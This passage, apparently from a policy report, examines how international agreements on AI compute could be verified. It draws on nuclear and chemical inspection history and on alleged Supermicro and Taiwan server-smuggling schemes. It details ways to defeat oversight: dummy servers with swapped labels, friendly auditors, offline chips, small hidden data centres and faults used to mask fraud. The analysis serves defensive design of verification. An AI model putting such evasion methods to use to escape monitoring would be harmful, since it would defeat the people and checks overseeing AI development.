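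The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures of a type used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to disguise them by planting trees. Samples from the waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated, but it refused access, saying the buildings were military. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, demanded a special inspection, and the agency's board backed him. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

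In April the IAEA told the Security Council that it could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The IAEA also offered to arrange to protect military secrets at the two sites. North Korea did not accept, and later accused the agency of fabricating the discrepancy. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium facilities for about eight years and postponed the question of what had happened earlier. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

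The inspectors had done their job. This case also supports combining a neutral inspectorate with a rival government. The agency's laboratory could show that the declaration was false but could not find the missing waste. American satellites could find the buildings, but an accusation based only on American intelligence would have been easier to dismiss. Even together, they could not get inspectors into the buildings, and other governments disagreed about how much pressure to apply.

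### South Africa's records

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s. It dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and publicly disclosed them in 1993. The IAEA then had to check that the government had declared all its highly enriched uranium, after an enrichment plant had run for more than a decade.

As in North Korea, the first calculations did not match the declaration. But South Africa opened its operating records and let inspectors visit the sites they asked for and question former staff. The inspectors worked through the plant's history and concluded that the declared quantity was consistent with what the plant could have produced. They found no sign that the weapons programme had continued.

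Some uncertainty remained, partly because the government had destroyed many weapon documents before it disclosed the programme. A state that later wants to prove it has stopped something needs records that outsiders can test, which is an argument for the hashed records in Cankaya's system.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, oversaw their removal during the country's civil war. By January 2016 facilities abroad and on an American ship had destroyed the whole declared stockpile.

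That probably prevented much worse attacks, but the OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. Its inspectors found traces of undeclared chemicals, and Syria amended its declaration many times. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the government for several later attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the team's findings and used its Security Council veto to block renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia opposed this too, but no country has a veto at the OPCW. The new investigators also blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. The rule for authorising an investigation therefore mattered as much as the inspectors' skill.

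After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the OPCW back. Destroying everything on Syria's declared list of chemical weapons had not shown that the list was complete, and in 2025 the OPCW believed there might be more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

### Visits between equals

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles without an international agency. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) later set limits on each side's long-range weapons, including a cap of 1,550 deployed warheads. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* and *New START at a Glance*.

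| Treaty | Visits allowed to each side | What inspectors checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, in force 1988 | 20 short-notice visits a year at first, later 15 and then 10; further visits to check initial stocks, watch missiles being destroyed and confirm that sites had closed; a permanent team outside a missile factory | That the banned missiles were gone and no new ones were leaving the factory | Inspections ended in May 2001; the United States withdrew in August 2019 |
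| New START, in force 2011 | 18 short-notice visits a year: ten Type One, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed ones | In Type One visits, the number of warheads on a missile the inspectors chose; in Type Two visits, non-deployed missiles, launchers and bombers | Inspections stopped in March 2020; Russia suspended the treaty in 2023; it expired in February 2026 |

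Under the INF Treaty and New START, neither side's inspectors went easy on the other to avoid trouble. The INF Treaty's permanent teams, of up to 30 people each, lived outside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and another in Magna, Utah, and checked vehicles as they left. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), each side had also made 105 short-notice visits by June 1994, exactly the number the treaty allowed. Under New START, the two sides carried out 328 inspections, close to the maximum allowed up to the start of the pandemic.

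The United States and Russia each accepted inspections because they wanted to inspect the other. This bargain can fail for reasons unrelated to the weapons. Both countries paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. The Arms Control Association reports that when the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused and claimed that the American plan would create "unilateral advantages" for the United States. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The association's *Russia Suspends New START* says that he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine before he would resume participation.

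Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but it stopped providing the information needed to check them. The United States responded with countermeasures, according to the nonprofit NTI. These punished Russia but did not restore what American inspectors had lost. US officials later judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The officials would have had much better evidence either way if inspectors had still been counting warheads.

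The INF Treaty shows a different weakness, which is that detecting a violation may not stop it. In 2014, thirteen years after the treaty's inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later explained that Russia had flown it more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and a shorter distance from a mobile one. The treaty allowed each kind of test, but together they helped Russia develop a banned mobile missile. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then admitted that it did but denied that it could fly more than 500 kilometres. American intelligence appears to have detected the violation, but Russia did not give up the missile, and the United States responded by leaving the treaty.

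No treaty now lets the United States and Russia inspect each other's long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's main limits for another year, but without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States let the treaty expire without formally replying to the offer, and that China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage.

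The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). President Trump did not rule out inspections in all three countries as part of future nuclear cuts, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Трамп не исключил инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, России и Китае* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that a similar dialogue, which also includes Britain and France, has produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010.

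Monitoring that does not need the host's permission has lasted better. A worldwide network of sensors detects nuclear explosions, although the treaty it was built for has never come into force. It recorded all six of North Korea's known tests, and North Korea could not have prevented this by expelling inspectors.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

Hosts worry that inspectors' equipment contains a spying device, and inspectors worry that the host will tamper with it. Under the missile treaties, the host could supply some of the equipment and examine the rest when it arrived. Inspectors could test their instruments on reference materials to check that the readings were still correct. The two sides also kept their measurements simple where they could. For example, New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design.

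Confirming that an object is a real warhead is harder because the radiation that identifies it also reveals something about its design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an information barrier to solve this problem. A detector measures the radiation inside a closed box, and a simple computer checks whether, for example, the object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or a red light. Britain and Norway later developed a similar device together.

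Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if an inspector may ask enough questions. An inspector who could change the mass threshold could halve the range of possible masses with each question, and after ten would know the mass to within about a thousandth of the original range. The parties therefore have to fix the questions in advance. This also limits what the inspector can discover, because a fake made well enough to pass the agreed tests would go undetected.

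The device that measures the warhead might give false readings. The host will not let the inspectors take it home afterward, because it may have recorded something secret. One solution is to build several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take some of the others, which have never been near a warhead, to their own laboratory to examine.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take four others apart. If the host has altered all ten, the laboratory will find out. If it has altered only one, the inspectors have just a 10% chance of using it. The host does best by altering two, but even then it has only an 11% chance of getting a false result without being caught, and the laboratory has a 67% chance of finding an altered copy. This assumes that the laboratory can recognise the alteration, which is reasonable for a simple detector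 but not for an AI chip with billions of transistors. Cankaya's design also relies on simple parts, in its case glass splitters and simple one-way links.

No arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm a real warhead. The method is a good model for the sealed clusters that would check AI work, but engineers have tested it mostly in exercises.

### Who controls the inspectors

An international inspectorate can also be captured, either by the states it inspects or by those that pay for it. The OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, won a second term without opposition in 2000. In 2002 the United States, which paid about 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. That April, 48 member states voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained.

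Bustani had been encouraging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have let his inspectors into the country while the United States was making its case for war. He believed this was the real reason for his dismissal. In 2003 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post. His case shows that a large funder can remove an inspector without a formal veto if enough other governments support the removal or do not oppose it.

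Pressure of this kind does not always succeed. The United States, the largest contributor to the IAEA's budget, could neither change the agency's finding on Iraq nor replace its head, Mohamed ElBaradei. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded Iraq two weeks later, and they found no such programme. In 2005 the US government opposed giving ElBaradei a third term, but it failed to win enough support and eventually dropped its objection.

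Governments can also capture inspectors by lending them staff. The UN commission that searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s relied heavily on experts whom governments supplied and paid. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss. The commission's successor employed its inspectors as UN staff.

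Host governments have some control over who inspects them. In September 2023 Iran withdrew permission for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed. A host can also influence an inspectorate without rejecting anyone, if the inspectorate's officials fear losing access for asking hard questions. METR is in a similar position at Anthropic, though its host is a company rather than a government.

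The IAEA also relies on national intelligence agencies for most of its leads on secret sites. Those agencies decide what to share, so they may report a rival's sites but withhold what they know about an ally's. Tips from several governments with different allies and an inspectorate's own research using public sources would each reduce this problem.

An AI inspectorate could protect itself better than the OPCW did in 2002. Its head could serve a single long term, and an independent tribunal could review any dismissal before it took effect. If a member that provided 22% of the budget stopped paying, a reserve equal to three months' spending would cover the gap for almost 14 months, long enough for other members to find the money. The treaty could let a host reject a few inspectors each year for good reason, but not let it reject everyone with relevant experience. These protections would not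 help if most members wanted the inspectors to fail.

### Which nuclear methods would work on AI chips

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined whether 24 of the IAEA's tools have equivalents for AI. Their feasibility depends heavily on who has to cooperate. For example, Krawec rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible, voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible, and compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware as having low feasibility for now.

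Twice a day, the IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts check the results. A similar database for AI could combine model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Krawec considers it practical because researchers could start it without asking any government or company.

These ratings measure how easy a tool is to introduce and are a weaker guide to whether it would catch a cheat. A hostile government cannot easily stop foreign researchers from collecting public information, but voluntary reports are of little use against a company or state that leaves out its violations. Compulsory inventories get the lowest rating because no international body has the power to demand them, but they would be the most useful of the three against a dishonest host, since inspectors could compare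 the list with the actual chips.

Baker is more optimistic about chips, if engineers develop secure ways to check them and governments start with a limited system they can expand. His rough estimates suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022. The table compares the main nuclear methods with their closest AI equivalents.

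| Nuclear method | Closest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of uranium and plutonium | List of chips by serial number and location | Chips can be counted, but copies of a model cannot |
| Measuring a random sample | Inspecting chips and rerunning hashed work | A chip's appearance does not show what it has computed |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on stored chips; cameras watching cables and doors | A working chip has to exchange data, so a seal is not enough |
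| Environmental samples | Surviving logs and other digital traces | An operator can erase data more thoroughly than radioactive dust |
| Additional Protocol visits | Short-notice visits to suspected data centres | Inspectors may arrive after the model has left |

Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once. If a plant receives 100 kilograms of uranium and ships 60, inspectors should be able to account for the other 40. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. Accounting can therefore help control who has the chips to train a powerful model, but cannot show where copies of the finished model have gone. Late discovery is also worse for a model than for uranium, because inspectors cannot put a copied model back under seal.

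Inspections may also be too infrequent. The IAEA sets its inspection schedule by how long a state would need to turn stolen material into a weapon, and typically checks every one, three or twelve months. Ten thousand chips at the speed assumed earlier would need 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a quarterly visit would arrive before they had finished. A hundred thousand chips would need less than 12 days. Verifying training on that scale would require continuous records, or at least a way to stop the operator from deleting records between visits.

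Chips also give off no radiation that would identify them at a distance. Inspectors would have to look for large buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment. Satellites can sometimes detect these, but many ordinary data centres have them too. However, inspectors can use attestation to confirm each chip's identity, which is an advantage over plutonium.

The comparison with arms control is weakest when a treaty limits how a model may behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect an AI system's potential harms beforehand. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious work. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons,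 because the devices are mobile and their owners have strong reasons to keep them secret.

Most operators of large AI data centres are private firms, so companies as well as governments might resist inspection. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and each state then orders its nuclear operators to keep accounts of their nuclear material. An AI treaty could work the same way, but inspectors might face a dishonest company in a country with an honest government, or a company under orders to help its government cheat. A multinational company may also keep copies of its billing and maintenance records in several countries, so the host government would not control all of them.

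Companies will also worry about losing trade secrets to foreign competitors. Nuclear firms had the same concern, and Japan pushed for particularly strict confidentiality rules. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers offered to accept IAEA inspections at their own civilian plants. The United States and China would probably have to make a similar offer if they wanted other countries to open their data centres to inspectors.

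Inspectors under an AI treaty will need to change their methods as the technology changes. The IAEA could adopt some new techniques by majority vote, and these spread quickly. The Additional Protocol needed each state's separate consent, which took years and left out some of the states that worried inspectors most. An AI treaty could avoid part of that delay by letting a majority approve new inspection methods from the beginning, though states with something to hide would have reason to oppose that clause.

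## Can the technical evidence be faked or avoided?

The best-documented attempt to fool inspectors of AI hardware, which involved no forged signatures, is the subject of a US criminal case involving Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send restricted servers to China: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside contractor.

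The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The company then allegedly used a logistics firm to repack servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

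Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges and goes on trial in March 2027. Chang had not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant.

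### Dummy servers and a "friendly" auditor

Supermicro's compliance team, which checks that sales follow export law, put holds on shipments and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the defendants responded by filling the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers. Company auditors inspected one of these sites in August 2025.

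Some of the same replicas were in a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before the inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then moved them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment.

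The US Department of Justice's statement does not suggest that the officer took a bribe or knew about the replicas. It describes an "attempt to pass an inspection", which leaves open whether the officer believed what he saw. Supermicro (2026) wrote in March that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and its own compliance team.

The evidence about the company's own auditors is more troubling. The indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that, according to prosecutors, a company auditor who should have been at one inspection was instead enjoying himself elsewhere at the buyer's expense. If that is true, at least one monitor accepted a favour and neglected his job, which is close to bribery.

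In August 2026 Supermicro announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found that its compliance staff acted in good faith. The company disciplined or dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development. Both accounts could be accurate if the friendly auditor came from outside the compliance team. But the company's own board commissioned the investigation. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) also reports that an earlier investigation, a 2024 review of 11 export transactions, found no sign that anyone had diverted products, though prosecutors say the smuggling was under way at the time.

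An outside expert told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. But Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove holds on shipments, which suggests that the problem was partly a lack of authority. Better detection alone might have produced more holds for them to remove. Preventing sales executives from overriding the compliance team's decisions would have been a more direct remedy.

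### What attestation would have caught

A replica contains no working AI chip, so it has no secret key to sign an inspector's random number. If all the servers in the warehouse were replicas, testing one would have exposed the fraud. If half were replicas, testing ten at random would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If 5% were replicas, the chance would have been only 40%, so an inspector who suspected a small theft would need to test many more servers.

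The inspector would have to choose the servers himself and start them. A storage warehouse may not have enough power for that, in which case he could take a few servers somewhere that does. He should also time the replies to check that the chip signing them is nearby.

A remote location check might have found the problem earlier, but only if the missing chips had responded. A smuggler can keep servers offline, and the check can't distinguish an offline server hidden in China from one in a crate in Malaysia. A deadline would make a missing response more informative. If every chip had to respond within 90 days of shipment or count as missing, a server shipped in late April 2025 would have been overdue by late July, more than four months before the Commerce Department's inspection.

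The restricted chips in the case included NVIDIA's B200, H100 and H200. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, which NVIDIA's monitoring service cannot attest. A regulator that relied on the service would still need to physically inspect a large stock of older chips.

If the buyer had installed the servers in Southeast Asia and secretly let a Chinese customer use them over the internet, neither check would have detected it, because every chip would still have been genuine and in the right place.

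### Insiders at the suppliers

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly exporting servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips illegally. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relies on a report by the trade newspaper Digitimes, describes the controls they allegedly evaded. Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold these servers only to approved buyers, who had to promise not to re-export them. An order for eight or more servers triggered an inspection of the site where the buyer would install them.

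A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech got approval and said it would install 130 servers in Taiwan. Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, placed the order on its behalf, which reportedly kept Supermicro from looking closely at Flying Tiger. Digitimes wrote that a system designed to track every unit "was defeated from the inside".

A court had already detained two Supermicro employees and an Albatron executive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*). Supermicro responded that any misconduct was by individual employees, whom it had suspended (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro*). These are accusations too, but they point to a weakness that better chips would not fix. A supplier's employee can help a smuggler without breaking any cryptography, by approving a false buyer or warning of an inspection.

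If each sale's details went directly to the regulator, an employee could not change the record alone. Final approval could also require someone who does not work for the seller and gains nothing from the sale. A buyer could still avoid inspection by splitting an order for 130 servers into 19 orders of seven or fewer, unless the seller added them together.

### When the owner can open the machine

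Researchers have defeated some commercial attestation systems when they had physical access to the hardware. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because a data centre's operator has physical access to its chips for years. A cloud company has some reason not to attack its customers' security, since it would lose business if they found out. A developer or government trying to hide a forbidden training run has much more to gain from defeating the checks.

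Engineers therefore propose supplementing the chip with guards, seals and cameras, which make it harder to open a server unnoticed. In the Supermicro case, surveillance footage became part of the prosecutors' evidence. But a camera can prevent tampering only if someone independent sees the footage in time.

Devices outside the chip can contradict a false attestation. If the chips are reported as idle while the building draws 8 megawatts, the operator has to explain the difference. Rerunning a sample of the recorded work is a stronger check, because altered firmware can misreport which model a chip is running but cannot make a different model reproduce the recorded answers. The separate network record that Harack and colleagues propose would remain reliable even if someone stole NVIDIA's key or NVIDIA secretly shared it.

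*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds a last resort for chips at known sites. If the other checks leave doubt, inspectors can switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off, and if necessary cut power to the whole building. An inspector can confirm the shutdown without trusting any signature from a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, expect the checks and shutdowns together to be technically sufficient to stop violations at monitored sites. They do not examine how two rival governments would verify each other's enforcement, or whether legal and commercial obstacles would prevent it.

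The table shows what each kind of check would add, and how someone might still avoid it.

| Deception | Evidence that could expose it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas in a warehouse | Timed, signed replies from servers the inspector picks | A friendly inspector who tests none |
| Real servers that leave after an inspection | Repeated location checks with a deadline | A false explanation for chips that stop answering |
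| Genuine chips that misreport their work | Rerunning a sample of recorded traffic | A cable that bypasses the recorder |
| Chips the verifier has never heard of | Factory records, satellites and informants | A site small enough to look ordinary |

The last of these is the hardest to deal with, because attestation and recomputation both begin with a chip that the verifier knows about.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

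According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate data centres holding about 3 million AI chips, or 15% of an estimated 20.2 million worldwide. It looked for candidate sites in public documents and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. It covered only large sites, so a more thorough search would find more chips.

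Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, many more than it could link to a building. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, not an estimate of how many chips anyone is hiding. Most of the chips probably belong to ordinary firms that have no reason to publish what they own. But the limit is not very reassuring, because if each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, a million together would reach the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations in about 28 hours.

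Inspectors also cannot locate chips just by knowing who owns them. The front company in the Supermicro case would have looked like the owner of $2.5 billion worth of servers, and its records would have listed them in the wrong country.

### Why small sites are hard to find

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. A data centre of that power may occupy perhaps only 2,000 square metres, but it has to remove the heat from all that electricity, so it usually has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. These are unusual on such a small building. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

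Smaller data centres can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure is based only on this test. An intelligence agency with better images and other sources might find smaller sites.

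Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. AI chips can draw steady power day and night, while an office uses much less after hours. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Utilities keep the records, so a government hiding a data centre could refuse to share them or order a utility to falsify them.

How much this matters depends on how much compute a violation requires. The table compares the 10^26 threshold in the state laws with the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It again assumes 10^15 operations per chip per second. Real training is slower, so the actual times would be longer.

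| Chips at one site | Power | Outward signs | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling equipment | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 32 years | 116 days |

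A treaty with a low threshold for training compute forbids more of the dangerous work but makes violations much easier to hide. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a site too small for satellites to find reliably would take impractically long to break the rule. At 10^24 FLOP, a hundred chips in a shipping container could break it in about four months.

Pressure to lower the threshold will probably grow, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell by two thirds every year, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^24 operations in a little over four years. Newer chips also fit more computing power into each building. Better methods for training over slow connections could let a cheat spread the work across several sites, each too small to attract attention.

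As the sites get smaller, inspectors also have more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts. Those figures include only known data centres, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use about as much electricity as a hundred chips. If a search left 1,000 suspicious buildings in one country, inspecting them all would take 50 years under the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year.

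These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Iraq put part of its secret nuclear programme next to buildings that inspectors regularly visited, and a government might similarly place AI chips in a complex that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. At that scale, staff who report violations may be more useful than satellites, but a site of a hundred chips needs so few people that it may have no one willing to report it.

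### Tracking chips from the factory

Keeping track of a new chip is easier than finding one that has disappeared. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore start counting chips at a few large, well-known sites.

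Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would record each chip during manufacture, testing and packaging, and follow it until technicians installed it in a monitored data centre. The system would normally bar transfers to anyone outside it, and production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not track. If it worked, verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new ones could reach secret sites. Any chips already hidden would wear out and become outdated.

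A lower compute threshold weakens this system much less than it weakens a satellite search, because inspectors count every chip, however few a violation requires. A secret chip factory would also be much larger and more complex than a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such factories to remain impractical for frontier chips in the coming years. Secret factories might become feasible if the threshold fell far enough, but by then hidden data centres would already be the greater problem.

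If tracking lost even one chip in a thousand from a stock of 20 million, the 20,000 missing chips could fill 200 sites of a hundred chips each. The danger would depend on how many of them one group could obtain.

The Supermicro and Taiwan cases show where such losses are likely. NVIDIA's chips left a small number of factories, then passed through a server manufacturer, distributors, brokers and supposed end users. Constantin reports that US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China around the beginning of October 2026. A register that stops at the server manufacturer would miss later diversions. To prevent them, someone independent has to confirm that the same chip that left the factory is working in the approved data centre, and check again later.

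A worldwide chip register would also require governments to cooperate. China makes its own AI chips, so the register would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC. Without that access, the United States could still track the chips it exports, but could not confirm how many China had in total.

### Fault or fraud

Even good evidence can have an innocent explanation. A chip may stop responding because it has broken, a technician has unplugged it, or someone is smuggling it. A failed recomputation may come from a software error or a secret training run. The check detects only a mismatch, so someone has to decide what caused it. A captured oversight body can protect a favoured company without falsifying any measurements, by attributing every fraud to a technical fault.

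The alleged Supermicro scheme depended on supplying such explanations. An auditor might have asked where the buyer would put so many servers. According to the indictment, Chang helped produce false leases that made it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space. The orders did exceed the available space, but the leases gave anyone who wanted to approve the next shipment a reason to do so.

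Repeated checks can separate faults from fraud if the parties know how often faults normally occur. In the earlier example of 5,000 daily checks, an honest prover caused about five alarms a day and a cheat about ten. One day's results might not be enough to tell them apart, since an honest prover will sometimes cause unusually many alarms by chance. Over 30 days, an honest prover should cause about 150 alarms and almost never as many as 200, while the cheat should cause about 300.

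This works only if everyone agrees that five alarms a day is normal. If a captured body could raise the official figure to ten, 300 alarms a month would look normal. So when the parties measure the fault rate beforehand, as Cankaya suggests, they should use equipment that both sides have examined and require both sides' consent to change the figure. They would need to repeat the test after major software updates, since a new version might make more or fewer errors.

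Broken chips raise the same problem. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, and between 2% and 4% normally fail each year. If 2,000 failed and the operator smuggled out another 1,000, it could report all 3,000 as broken and stay within the expected range. Counting more carefully would not help, because the uncertainty is about the normal failure rate. The operator should have to hand over each broken chip, since it cannot hand over one that is running in a secret data centre. The inspector would need to examine the chip itself and not only its label.

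Some faults will never have a clear cause. An agreement could allow a fixed number of unexplained mismatches and treat any beyond that as a failure to demonstrate compliance, without requiring proof of intent. The IAEA already does something similar when it reports that it cannot verify a country's declaration. An honest operator with unreliable equipment would sometimes be investigated unfairly, so the first consequence should be a closer inspection. Penalties should follow only if the operator cannot resolve the problem or refuses to cooperate.

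The body that classifies mismatches should also publish, for each developer, how many it found and how many it attributed to faults. These totals would reveal little about a company's models, but outsiders could notice if one developer had twice as many supposed faults as the others. A captured body might publish false totals, so at least one monitor outside its control should receive the original results and count the mismatches itself.

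## Who acts on a finding when the government is captured?

An outside monitor with the original results can show that a regulator is protecting a company, but it cannot fine the company or switch off its chips. Someone with legal power has to do that, and sceptics think every design for honest oversight eventually fails at this step.

### The case that nothing survives capture at the top

Even perfect detection deters nobody if a captured official cuts the penalty to zero. Inspectors found that North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration was false, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb 14 years later.

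A company with enough political influence may be able to get a rule changed instead of breaking it. Birhane and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped draft, grew weaker at each stage until its human-rights protections were optional. They also cite reports that the European Commission took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the Act had fully taken effect.

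In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder to legally stop the release of a dangerous model than under current law. Companies often suggest bills, and Congress had not adopted this one.

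Sceptics add that every monitor answers to someone. A regulator can check the auditors, and a minister can check the regulator, but the chain ends with a person nobody checks. Groups outside government also depend on others. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said in November that many AI safety groups privately agreed with a public statement against Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "almost, but not entirely" captured the groups meant to hold it accountable. He helped promote the statement, and his claim is hard to check because he named none of the groups.

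The argument is strongest in a country where one party controls the legislature, the courts and the prosecutors. Power in the United States is more divided. Birhane and colleagues say a presidential order bans state regulation of AI, but California's SB 53 is still in force and Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. A president generally can't end a state law without Congress or a court.

### When the enforcer earns money from the trade

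A government can also have a financial interest in the trade it is supposed to control. The United States allowed NVIDIA to sell its H200 chip to China on condition that the government took a share. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government charged an import tariff.

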